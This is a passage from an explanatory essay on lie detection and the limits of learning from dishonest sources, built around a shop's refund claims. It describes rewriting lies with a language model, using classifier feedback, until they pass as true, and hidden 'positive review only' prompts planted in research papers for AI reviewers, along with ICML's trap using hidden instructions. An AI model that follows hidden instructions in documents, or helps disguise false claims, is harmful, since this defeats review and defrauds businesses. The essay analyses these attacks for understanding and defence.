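The two experiments are reasonably consistent. People tend to resist a machine's accusation when they haven't asked for it, but a minority will pay for a verdict and then follow it almost every time. A company that wants staff to check its detector's verdicts can't assume that they will question them, because staff who went looking for confirmation may well defer to the detector.

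Resisting the detector's accusations is not always a mistake. Half of the statements in these experiments were lies, so ignoring an accusation often meant missing a lie. If only one weekend plan in twenty were false, and everyone's error rates for lies and for truths stayed the same, the detector's accuracy would fall to 54%, while the unaided judges would be right 74% of the time because they accuse fewer people.

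## What happens when people adapt to the detector or game the rule?

Most of the liars in these studies did not know how a detector would judge them, but a customer who wants a free mug every month has a reason to find out. Suppose honest complaints mention times and places more often than invented ones do, and a detector has learned to give those details a large weight. Once liars learn this, they can easily add "at about quarter past nine, on the kitchen table". The detector will still give those details the same weight, even though they are now weak evidence that a mug broke. The pattern in the old data was real, but it held only because liars had no reason to change what they wrote.

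Researchers use the term *adaptive adversary* for a deceiver who learns how a system decides and changes behaviour accordingly. How much damage they can do depends on how hard it is to fake the cues the system uses. Inventing a time is easy unless somebody checks it, but producing a courier's record of a damaged parcel is much harder.

### Rewriting a lie until it passes

Pfründer and colleagues measured how well people and a language model can disguise a lie from a classifier. They built the classifier on ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model, and trained it on 4,542 short personal stories, some true and some invented. It was right about 78% of the time on 505 stories it had not seen.

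Each attacker rewrote one story to make the classifier judge a lie as true or a true story as a lie. The rewrite had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, the attacker saw the classifier's new verdict and its confidence. Attackers had up to ten attempts and stopped once the verdict flipped. The researchers ran 330 attacks with human volunteers and 330 with Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. They dropped attacks that broke the rules, including 70 in which a person strayed too far from the original story. That left 223 attacks by people and 278 by Llama.

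One story described taking a niece out for breakfast, and the classifier rated it deceptive with 84% confidence. A volunteer toned down the prose, changing the "most delicious and tasty waffles known to man" to waffles that the pair "just enjoyed". After this single attempt, the classifier rated the story truthful with 78% confidence.

| Attacker | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies | AUC after the attacks |
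|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 0.77 |

Before the attacks, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks true stories above lies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Llama got nine lies in ten past the classifier, even though the AUC in the last column suggests it was the weaker attacker. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Llama's rewrites were rated as more truthful whether it was supposed to make them seem truthful or deceptive, because they had more sensory detail and fewer words about thinking. The lies therefore passed the cut-off for truth, but most of the true stories still ranked above them. A stricter cut-off would catch some of those lies.

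People could also make true stories look false, by moving the same features in the opposite direction. This lowered the AUC, but it matters little to a refund desk because honest customers don't want to sound as if they're lying. The most useful figure for the desk is the share of lies that passed as true.

#### The effect of selection and feedback

The researchers used only stories that the classifier had already judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so it had made no errors on them at the start. The 0.86 was measured on the whole test set, which means the fall from 0.86 to 0.59 compares two different groups of stories.

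Selection also affects the success rates. It raises them because a very confident verdict depends partly on chance details of the wording, so almost any rewording will tend to make the classifier less confident. But it also lowers them by leaving out borderline lies, which an attacker could have made to pass as true more easily, and lies that the classifier had missed from the start.

To measure the effect of rewording alone, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the same stories once, without mentioning deception. After that, 35.4% of the lies passed as true. When they told Llama the aim, 53.8% passed on the first attempt, and further attempts with feedback raised the total to 90.6%. Rewording alone therefore produced a large part of the effect, so a lie could pass as true because somebody had translated or summarised it with no bad intent.

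A customer who files one claim gets a single verdict with no confidence score, so the 54% figure is a better guide to that case than the 91% figure. But someone with a dozen accounts can try a dozen times and can learn from whether each refund is paid or refused.

The 74% detector normally catches 37 of the 50 lies in 1,000 messages and wrongly flags 247 honest ones. If every liar used a language model once and 53.8% of those 37 lies escaped detection, the detector would catch 17, and about 6% of its flags would be correct. If liars could try repeatedly and get feedback, it would catch three or four, and only 1.4% of its flags would be correct, compared with 5% if messages were flagged at random.

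This assumes that the result applies to other detectors, although Pfründer and colleagues attacked only one. It also assumes that honest customers write their own complaints. If they used language models too, the detector would also rate their messages as more truthful. It would then flag fewer honest customers, but mainly because it would be accepting nearly everybody.

This experiment did not test whether the same rewrites would fool human readers. People start only about four percentage points above guessing, so they have less accuracy to lose.

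### A published threshold

A company that expects people to adapt can plan for it when it sets the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a rule *f* and publishes it. Contestant stands for everyone whom the rule affects. After seeing *f*, Contestant can change a person's features from *x* to Δ(*x*), at a cost. If *h*(*x*) is the correct decision for the person's real features, the two players want to maximise different things:

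Jury: the share of people for whom *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*)

Contestant: the value of being accepted − the cost of the changes

Jury sets the rule before people react to it, so the best rule is the one that works after they have reacted. That may differ from the rule that best fits past data.

Suppose applicants deserve acceptance if their true score is at least 60. Acceptance is worth the effort of faking ten points, so assume applicants will fake up to ten points but no more. If the company publishes a threshold of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can get in. If it raises the threshold to 70, only those with a true score of 60 or more can. The company then accepts exactly the right people, provided that every deserving applicant with a true score below 70 fakes, since an honest applicant with a 65 would be rejected.

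How bad that is depends on how many people are willing to fake. If there were ten applicants at each score from 50 to 69, for example, 100 undeserving and 100 deserving applicants would be close to the line.

| Share willing to fake | Threshold | Undeserving applicants accepted | Deserving applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Half | 70 | 0 | 50 |
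| One in five | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| One in five | 70 | 0 | 80 |

The higher threshold makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of these applicants would fake. Below that share, most of the people it turns away are honest. A compromise such as 65 lets in some fakers and turns away some honest people, and it never makes fewer mistakes in total than the better of the two thresholds.

The arrangement is wasteful even when everyone fakes and the company makes no mistakes. The 100 deserving applicants between 60 and 69 together spend 550 on faking, out of a total benefit of 1,000, to get what they already deserved.

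Faking is also easier for some people than for others. If one applicant can fake points with half the effort the others need, that applicant can add 20 points and pass a threshold of 70 with a true score of 50, while an honest applicant with 69 is rejected. If a language model cuts everyone's effort to a tenth, faking 100 points becomes worthwhile to get accepted. The company would then need a threshold of 160 to keep out undeserving applicants, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. Llama's cheap, fast rewrites suggest that written statements are close to this situation.

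#### When the best rule is hard to find

With a single score and a simple cost per point, the best threshold is easy to work out. A real application has many features, and changing one may make another easier or harder to change. Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs can take any form, finding a rule close to the best is *NP-hard*. No known method can solve every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and an efficient one would also solve many other problems that computer scientists consider intractable. The result holds even if Jury knows the correct decision for every person in advance, so the difficulty comes from predicting and offsetting people's reactions.

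Jury might settle for a rule that no small adjustment would improve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even such a rule, unless two classes of problems that most experts think are different are in fact the same.

Both proofs concern the hardest cases a mathematician can construct. Designing a shop's returns policy may be much easier, and the shop only needs a rule that loses less money than the alternatives, not the best possible one. But the proofs do rule out a general method that efficiently turns any detector into a manipulation-proof one.

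The game also assumes that everyone knows the rule and reacts to it perfectly. Keeping the rule secret slows people down, but Pfründer and colleagues' attackers never saw the classifier's weights and managed with only its verdicts and confidence scores.

### Text that only the machine reads

Some researchers have tried to game AI judges by hiding instructions in their papers. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found commands such as "positive review only" in 17 research papers from 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder. Most of the papers came from computer science departments. The commands were in white text on a white background, often in a tiny font, so a person would see blank space, but a language model that processed the file could treat the words as an instruction.

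A hidden command need not contain any false statement about the research, but it is still gaming because it gets a paper through review while defeating the purpose of the review. It has no effect on a referee who reads the printed page.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, called the practice scientific misconduct. ICML had banned its reviewers from using language models to write reviews, so in theory the commands should have had no effect. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers replied that an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

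Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* quotes one author, an anonymous professor at Waseda University, who defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use A.I." But to expose those reviewers, a hidden message only has to leave a recognisable trace in the review, which it can do without asking for praise.

#### Turning the trick on reviewers

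*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers built such a trap the following year for reviewers who had agreed to work without language models. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's file for any language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair was below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer was pointing out the hidden text.

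The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. It also removed 51 people from reviewing because more than half of their reviews had failed the check.

The method was public for almost the whole review period, so reviewers could have evaded it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they probably caught only the most careless, which makes 1% a minimum. Even so, hundreds of people could have adapted but didn't. A known cue can still catch some people who break a rule to save effort, because evading it also takes effort, but someone who makes a living from refund fraud is less likely to be careless.

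The random phrases also helped, because a reviewer who knew how the trap worked still didn't know which phrases to delete from a particular review. The trap would have been much weaker if every paper had contained the same two phrases.

Hidden instructions do not always work. In the organisers' tests, most models followed them more than 80% of the time, and the rate may have depended on how a model read the file. The organisers also asked for two odd phrases, which is a smaller request than a favourable judgment, so we can't tell from the tests how many of the 17 papers would have gained from their hidden instructions.

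Some researchers dislike conference organisers' use of the same trick, hidden prompts, to catch AI peer reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, one of them, Atito, calls it a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, considers it workable.

#### Job applications

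Job seekers can also game software that screens résumés. Hospitality Net's *What Shall We Do When Job Seekers Cheat the AI Hiring Systems?* describes applicants who copy the job description into their résumé, sometimes in invisible text, so that it contains all the words the software searches for. The article recommends that employers add plagiarism detection to the screening software.

A check like that could catch copied job descriptions quite reliably, because the employer wrote the original. Invisible text is also easy to expose by comparing the words in the file with the words on the visible page. It is harder to counter an applicant who asks a language model to rephrase real experience in the employer's preferred vocabulary. That applicant may not have lied, but the rephrasing still makes the screening score less informative.

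### Do people lie more to machines?

People may also lie more often because they are dealing with a machine, which would raise the base rate of lies. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo tested this in *No one is watching* (2026), using a pilot study and three experiments with British participants.

In the pilot, 94 people read about a traveller named Sam who had lost luggage worth £500 and could claim up to £1,500 without proof. They estimated how much Sam would ask for. Their estimates averaged £726 if a human employee handled the claim and £807 if an AI did.

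In the three experiments, participants imagined that a shop's chat assistant had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop, and rated how likely they were to keep quiet about it. Among the 128 people in the first experiment, the average was 5.41 out of 7 when the assistant was an AI and 4.74 when it was a person named Alex. The gap was about the same size in the second experiment, which had 241 people. However, the second experiment's published standard deviations of about 2.5 are impossible for averages that high on the stated seven-point scale, so something must have been reported incorrectly.

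In the third experiment, 196 people also had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake. Their choices did not differ significantly between the AI and the human assistant, and the difference in their ratings was not quite significant.

Espartel and colleagues think that people feel less judged by a machine. In the third experiment, participants rated their worry about the assistant's opinion of them at around 3.1 when the assistant was a person and 1.5 when it was an AI. Some had first written about a time when they felt judged, but this made them no more worried about the AI's opinion. Reminders to be honest may therefore do little. In the second experiment, feeling unjudged mattered most for people who placed little importance on being moral and believed the shop would never notice.

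Kim, Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in an earlier paper, *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, and attributed it to customers expecting to feel less guilty afterwards. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) reports that job applicants also intend to fake more when the interviewer is an AI, partly because of how well they think it can detect faking compared with a human. The size of this increase depended on how conscientious the applicants were and whether a senior executive had issued a warning.

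These results are only suggestive. Keeping quiet about a shop's mistake isn't a lie. Only Espartel and colleagues' pilot involved a false claim, and it asked what somebody else would do. All of their scenarios were imaginary, and the effect faded in the test that came closest to a decision. The motive for lying probably matters too. A customer who exaggerates to get money may find a machine an easier target, but someone who wants to look impressive has little reason to exaggerate to software.

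Even a modest effect would change the results at a refund desk. Suppose replacing staff with an AI agent raised the share of false claims from 5% to 8%. The 74% detector would miss 21 lies in every 1,000 messages instead of 13. Its precision would rise from 13% to 20% because there were more lies to find, so a manager who watched only precision would think the system had improved.

### Can retraining keep up?

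A company could respond by collecting lies that people have disguised with language models and retraining its detector to recognise them.

Pfründer and colleagues' data offer some support for this, since two simple classifiers could tell original stories from rewritten ones about 80% of the time. But these classifiers had learned to recognise rewriting, and many honest people ask a language model to tidy up a complaint. A detector that treated rewriting as a sign of lying would flag them too. To learn to tell rewritten lies from rewritten truths, it would need many reliably labelled examples of both.

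Spam filtering is the longest-running contest of this kind. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated it as a game and built a filter that accounted for how a spammer would reword a message to get past it. Against a simulated spammer, the filter did much better than a conventionally trained one. But it was given the changes the spammer could make and how much each would reduce the spammer's gain, which the designers of a real filter have to guess.

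Theoretical results are less encouraging about systems that learn as they go. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) considers a system that judges people one at a time and revises its rule after each mistake. If the system follows a fixed procedure, people can force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of disguises available to each of them, even when a rule it could have chosen would have made none. Retraining can still succeed eventually, but it takes more mistakes as the number of disguises grows, and people can use language models to produce a great many.

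Spam filters have kept email usable through more than two decades of attacks. They have two advantages that a lie detector lacks. Recipients mark unwanted messages within hours, so the filter constantly receives new labels. Filters also look beyond the wording, at signals such as the sender's record and the number of identical messages going out. A spammer can change the words for free but has to pay for new addresses and servers, and needs to reach many people to make money.

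Payment fraud is a harder case because banks find out later which charges were fraudulent. A cardholder may not notice a false charge until the monthly statement, and the bank then has to settle the dispute. Banks can also use evidence that is hard to imitate, such as the customer's usual phone and spending habits. They still lose money to fraud, so they keep up only in the sense that they limit losses enough to stay in business.

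Delayed labels can sharply reduce the share of lies a detector catches. Suppose a freshly trained detector catches 74% of lies, and liars need a week to find a disguise that cuts this to 34%, as a single Llama rewrite would. A company that retrains every week stays near 74%, while one that retrains every four weeks averages 44%. If reliable labels take six weeks to arrive, retraining more often doesn't help, because the detector would be training on disguises at least six weeks old.

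Most refund claims are never verified as honest or false. Staff investigate the claims that the detector flags, so they confirm only the lies it could already catch, and the lies it misses go into the training data as honest claims. Each round of retraining then makes the detector more likely to accept similar lies.

A shop can avoid this by checking a random sample of the claims it would otherwise accept, for instance by asking for the mug back. The shop pays postage and annoys some honest customers, but it gets labels that liars cannot influence by changing their wording. The checks also make lying riskier, however well the customer writes.

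## What can be learned from sources that may lie?

A system that has only what people tell it, and nothing to check it against, faces limits that a better program cannot remove. Computer scientists and economists have worked out several of these limits exactly, and many of the proofs use the same short argument.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a mug arrived in pieces. The customer may be honest, or the mug may have arrived whole and a liar may have sent exactly the same message. If the shop's rule for deciding claims is based only on the message, it accepts the claim with the same probability *p* in both cases. It wrongly rejects the honest customer with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly pays the liar with probability *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1 for any such rule.

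This is the *indistinguishability argument*. Extra intelligence or computing power doesn't help, because the same input leads to the same verdict whether the message is true or a lie. The argument applies equally to a clerk who reads the message. The shop can still use the base rate. If only one such message in twenty is a lie, it does best to believe them all.

Most liars imitate honest people imperfectly. Let *d* be the largest difference that any test of the messages could find between the share of honest messages that pass and the share of lies that pass. Then

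share of honest messages rejected + share of lies accepted ≥ 1 − *d*

A detector that is right 74% of the time on both lies and truths has error rates that add up to 52%, so *d* must be at least 0.48 for the messages in its test. If liars learned to write so well that *d* fell to 0.2, no detector could be more than 60% accurate on an even mix of lies and truths.

### When some of the examples are malicious

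The same argument limits what a program can learn from examples when a liar has supplied some of them. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives some examples labelled genuine and others labelled false. It must find a rule that misclassifies less than a fraction *e* of genuine cases and less than a fraction *e* of false ones. It must do so with high probability, whatever the true rule is and however common each kind of case is. Each example has a fixed probability of being replaced with anything an adversary chooses, and the adversary knows the true rule and everything the learner has done.

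Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below *e* once the malicious share of examples reaches *e*/(1 + *e*). For a target error rate of 5%, that share is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The result holds for any number of examples, as long as the possible rules include two that disagree in the way the next example describes.

Suppose a shop receives four kinds of complaint photo. Photos of shattered mugs are always genuine, and photos copied from a catalogue are always false. One of the other two kinds, broken handles and cracked bases, is genuine and the other is false, but the shop doesn't know which.

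| | If broken handles are genuine | If cracked bases are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Honest examples labelled genuine | 950 shattered mugs, 50 handles | 950 shattered mugs, 50 bases |
| Malicious examples labelled genuine | 50 bases | 50 handles |
| Honest examples labelled false | 950 catalogue pictures, 50 bases | 950 catalogue pictures, 50 handles |
| Malicious examples labelled false | 50 handles | 50 bases |

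The shop receives the same 2,100 examples in both columns. Handles and bases each make up 5% of the honest examples with their label, so a rule that gets either one wrong misses the target. No rule gets both handles and bases right in both columns. The liar needed only 50 of every 1,050 examples, the 4.8% in the theorem.

One assumption is that the learned rule always gives the same answer to the same case. A rule that decided each handle and base by coin toss would be wrong on 2.5% of genuine and 2.5% of false complaints, which meets the target. But if the liar uses the same trick with 100 disputed examples per 1,000 honest ones, coin tosses also give a 5% error. The limit for such random rules is therefore 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*), or about 9.1%.

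#### Why malice is worse than carelessness

Random mistakes do far less harm than deliberate ones. If a clerk flips 40% of labels at random, 60% are still right, and a learner with enough examples will find the correct pattern. For some kinds of rule, learners can cope with random errors in nearly half of the labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) treats the distinction between benign and adversarial errors as basic to the field. A company that knows 3% of its data is wrong therefore can't judge how much harm the errors will do until it knows whether somebody chose which 3%.

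The malicious examples do the most damage when they concern rare cases. If broken handles made up 30% of genuine complaints, the liar would need about 23% of the examples to make them look the same as bases. A program trained on slightly dishonest data can be reliable on common complaints but fail on a rare one that a liar has targeted.

With enough examples, a learner can still meet its target if the malicious share is below a quarter of *e*, or 1.25% for a 5% target. It does this by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing. As the malicious share approaches the limit, the learner needs many more examples. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that the number grows at least in proportion to *e*/Δ², where Δ is the distance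 to the limit. For a 5% target, that expression is 500 when the malicious share is one percentage point below the limit and 50,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

A learner that receives examples of only one kind is much easier to fool. Suppose a genuine claim must have one particular feature out of 21, and the learner must identify it from genuine claims alone. Each of the 20 irrelevant features is missing from 0.25% of the honest examples. A liar adds just enough examples without the essential feature to make all 21 features missing equally often. Without false claims for comparison, the learner can't tell which one matters. For rules of this type, Kearns and Li put the limit at *e*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of features, so here it falls from 4.8% to 0.25%.

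A small amount of trusted data can show which kind of complaint is genuine. Suppose the shop with the handles and bases takes a random sample of genuine complaints, verifying each one by hand. If the real kind, whether handles or bases, makes up 5% of genuine complaints, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. That one example would settle a question that a million examples from the tainted source could not, as long as liars can't influence how the shop collects the sample.

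Real liars rarely know as much about the program they are trying to fool as the adversary in the theorem does, so a program may well tolerate more than 4.8% bad data. But the theorem also makes the task easier in one way, because it assumes that the honest examples come from the same mix of cases the program will judge later.

### Agreement among parties who may lie

A shop may also rely on several parties, such as a courier, a warehouse and an online marketplace, that pass on what others have told them. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked when the honest members of such a group can agree despite the liars. They were interested in computers with faulty parts, but described them as generals camped around a city. A commander orders each lieutenant to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell one another what they heard. Any of them may be a traitor,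 including the commander. The loyal generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no procedure works. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant A to attack, and Lieutenant B tells A that the commander said to retreat. If B is lying, A must attack, because the loyal commander ordered it. If the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders, A hears the same messages, so A must still attack. By the same reasoning, B, who in this case was told to retreat, must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

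In larger groups, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. If a procedure worked for 3*m* generals with *m* traitors, three generals could use it to solve the three-general problem by each playing the parts of *m* generals, but that problem cannot be solved.

Among four generals, the loyal ones can agree on a plan even if one general is a traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three reports he has, one from the commander and one from each of the other lieutenants. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true reports each. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same decision.

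The two-thirds figure applies to groups that must reach agreement by relaying messages. A shop that hears directly from several witnesses to the same event can follow the majority if more than half are honest. If exactly half are lying, the shop can't tell from the reports which half it is.

#### What signatures change

In the three-general case, B can misquote the commander because A has no way to check. Lamport and colleagues showed that the loyal generals can agree, no matter how many traitors there are, if they sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge and anyone can verify. B can't invent an order to retreat, because it would lack the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants compare them, realise who the traitor is, and both fall back on a default such as retreat.

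A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but a signed message can still be a lie. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method only ensures that every processor uses the same ones. If a camera signed its photographs, the signature would prove that a picture of a hair in a meal was authentic, but not how the hair got there. Signatures help most against people who tell different stories to different listeners. If a customer signs a statement telling a shop that a vase arrived broken, and another telling an insurer that it broke a month later, the two statements together prove that the customer lied.

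Several of the assumptions often fail online. The two-thirds rule counts parties, but one person can open many accounts. Ten honest reviewers can cope with four dishonest ones but not five, so one liar with five accounts could defeat them. Signatures don't fix this unless somebody checks that each one belongs to a different person. Thieves can also steal the secret keys used for signing. A liar can copy a signature from an old message, so Lamport and colleagues recommend sequence numbers. Without them, a customer could support two refund claims with one genuine damage report from a courier.

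### Talk that costs nothing

The adversaries discussed so far will say anything that causes a mistake. Most people who lie want something more specific, and telling part of the truth may help them get it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with slightly different interests when lying carries no penalty and nobody can check what is said. Economists call such communication *cheap talk*.

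Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, works through the simplest version, which suits a regional manager who asks head office for a budget. The manager knows the region's real need, *m*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of pounds, say). Head office chooses a budget *y* and wants it to match the need. The manager wants a little more than the need, by an amount *b* called the bias:

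head office's payoff = −(*y* − *m*)²

manager's payoff = −(*y* − *m* − *b*)²

Let *b* be 1/20, or £50,000. If head office believed every figure, a manager who needed £400,000 would ask for £450,000. Head office would start to subtract £50,000, managers would add another £50,000, and soon head office could learn nothing from an exact figure.

Vaguer statements can survive. Suppose the manager says only which of several intervals contains the need, and head office pays the midpoint of that interval. For this to last, a manager whose need falls exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighbouring answers. The manager's ideal budget, the cut-off plus *b*, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints. If *a*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ₊₁ are successive cut-offs, this gives

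*a*ᵢ₊₁ = 2*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* (0.2 here) longer than the one before. Three intervals of length *L*, *L* + 0.2 and *L* + 0.4 fill the range from 0 to 1 when *L* is 2/15. The cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15, or about 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals don't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2.

So the manager can convey at most whether the need is small, medium or large, and head office will pay about £67,000, £300,000 or £733,000 respectively. A manager who needs £400,000 would like £450,000 and truthfully says "medium", because £300,000 is closer to £450,000 than £733,000 is. "Large" covers the widest range of needs because the manager is always tempted to exaggerate the need.

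The same calculation gives these results for other biases. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between budget and need.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Typical error in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | £57,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | £126,000 |
| £100,000 | 2 | £176,000 |
| £250,000 or more | 1 | £289,000 |

With a single interval, the manager's answer conveys nothing, and head office pays £500,000 whatever the manager says. With two intervals, one must be longer than the other by 4*b*, so once *b* reaches 1/4 the longer one would fill the whole range, leaving no room for the other.

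The manager doesn't gain from exaggerating, because head office allows for it and the average budget still equals the average need. The imprecision hurts the manager as well as head office. Both would be better off if the manager could promise to be honest and head office could rely on that promise.

The theorem holds for much more general preferences than these. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and gave a correct proof of the same conclusion in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*. The intervals are the best case. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that there is always another stable outcome, in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores it.

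#### Why a refund desk is a harder case

The manager's interests overlap with head office's, since the manager doesn't want a budget that is far too big. But someone who claims a refund usually just wants the money, whether or not the mug broke. Sobel shows that cheap talk conveys nothing if every speaker prefers the same response from the listener, because they will all say whatever gets that response.

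Yet people's claims carry some information, because people are more honest than the theory assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005) reports that speakers in experiments revealed more of the truth, and listeners relied more on what they said, than the theory predicts even in its most informative stable outcome. *Strategic Information Transmission* (2017), a survey of such experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim, describes one in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers did not. Theory predicted that the sellers' claims would be worthless and nothing would sell. Instead, buyers often believed inflated claims and paid too much. The extra trust led to more trade, but buyers bore much of the cost.

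#### Ways to get more from cheap talk

Closer interests help most, as the table shows, and a firm can sometimes bring them closer by changing what people are paid for. It can also ask more than one person. If one adviser shares the firm's interests only on price and another only on location, the firm can trust each on that question. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested this idea with volunteers in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* and found that listeners could get more information from two speakers than from one. The method works only if the advisers don't collude.

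Oddly, an unreliable channel can also help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, proved that in the budget game a small chance of messages getting garbled makes both sides better off for almost every bias. A related survey method relies on the same kind of doubt. An employer asks staff to roll a die in private, answer "yes" on a six, and otherwise say truthfully whether they have ever stolen from work. A "yes" no longer proves theft, so a thief has less reason to lie. If 25% answer "yes" and everyone follows the instructions, the share of thieves *p* satisfies

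0.25 = 1/6 + (5/6) × *p*

which gives 10%. The employer learns how common theft is without learning who the thieves are. The method still requires staff to have at least a slight preference for honesty, because a thief could always say "no".

### Signals that cost liars more

A claim is more believable if liars would have to spend more money or effort to make it than honest people would. The economist Michael Spence's original example was education. Suppose employers will pay an extra £30,000 over several years to workers they believe are able. A year of study costs able workers £10,000 in money and effort, and costs less able workers £20,000 because they find it harder. A two-year course costs less able workers £40,000, which is more than they would gain, but costs able workers only £20,000. Only able workers take it, so employers can trust the qualification even if the course teaches nothing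 useful.

Sobel calls the essential requirement the *single-crossing condition*, which in this example means that extra study must always cost able workers less than it costs others. He also notes that the arrangement is wasteful. Here, each able worker spends £20,000 to prove an ability they already knew they had.

Warranties work in a similar way. If a replacement kettle costs a seller £40, a warranty costs 80p per kettle sold when 2% of the kettles fail, but £12 when 30% fail. If customers will pay £5 more for a kettle with a warranty, offering one is profitable only for the reliable seller. A warranty is therefore evidence of reliability, unless an unreliable seller plans to close the business before the claims come in.

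Technology can make a signal useless by making it easy for everyone to produce. If software cut the cost of study to £5,000 a year for all workers, both groups would take the two-year course. A longer course wouldn't help, because it would cost the able workers as much as the others. The published threshold in strategic classification fails for the same reason, and so does a carefully written complaint now that a language model can produce one.

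Conscience and the fear of being caught also discourage lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories assume either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold information but not lie. It studies the cases in between, where people can lie but have some reason not to. Blume, Board and Kawamura describe a related result in which everyone exaggerates but the listener can still recover the whole truth. This requires a scale with no upper end, because otherwise people near the top run out of room to exaggerate and start to give the same answer.

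### Evidence that people can withhold but not fake

If a listener can verify claims, even self-interested speakers may reveal everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981 for sellers who can stay silent about quality but can't lie about it.

In a simple example, ten sellers have used phones worth £10, £20 and so on up to £100. Each can show a free, unforgeable certificate of the phone's value. If nobody shows one, buyers pay the average, £55. Every seller with a phone worth £60 or more then gains by showing the certificate. The remaining phones are worth £30 on average, so the sellers of the £40 and £50 phones show theirs too. The average falls to £20, then £15, until only the seller of the £10 phone has nothing to gain. Buyers learn every phone's value because they take a missing certificate as a sign of low value.

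The result requires buyers to know that a certificate exists and costs nothing to show. Also, some evidence can prove a claim but not its opposite. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove skill by playing well, but can't prove a lack of skill, because anyone can play badly on purpose.

A refund desk can use silence in the same way, with some caution. Suppose the shop asks for the broken mug back on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. None of the 50 liars sends one, but neither do 10% of the honest customers, who have already thrown the pieces away. Of the 145 customers who send nothing, 50, or 34%, are lying. Only 13% of the messages flagged by the 74% detector were lies, and it missed a quarter of the lies. But the other 95 silent customers are honest, so silence doesn't prove that a customer is lying. Someone who regrets buying the mug could also pass the check by smashing it and returning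 the pieces.

A customer's photograph used to be fairly good evidence of damage, because most customers couldn't convincingly fake one. As image generators improve, a photo becomes closer to an unsupported claim.

### The same limits for people

These results apply to people and machines alike. A clerk and a program that receive the same forged message face the same limit on what they can learn from it. The theorems don't show which of them would get closer to that limit, but they do show that a fair comparison has to give both the same evidence, because a small amount of the right evidence can matter more than any difference in skill.

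Mollie Warrington's staff had this advantage over a general image checker because they had made the mugs. A program trained on photographs of mugs the staff had broken themselves would have some of it too, unlike a new employee who had never held one of the mugs.

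## Does checking claims against facts and incentives work better?

Warrington's staff could compare the customer's photograph with their own mugs, so they didn't have to judge whether the customer sounded honest. A program can do something similar if it has something to check the claim against, such as records of what happened, past dealings with the speaker, or a model of what the speaker would gain by lying. All of these are much harder for a liar to change than the wording of a message.

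### What would the speaker gain?

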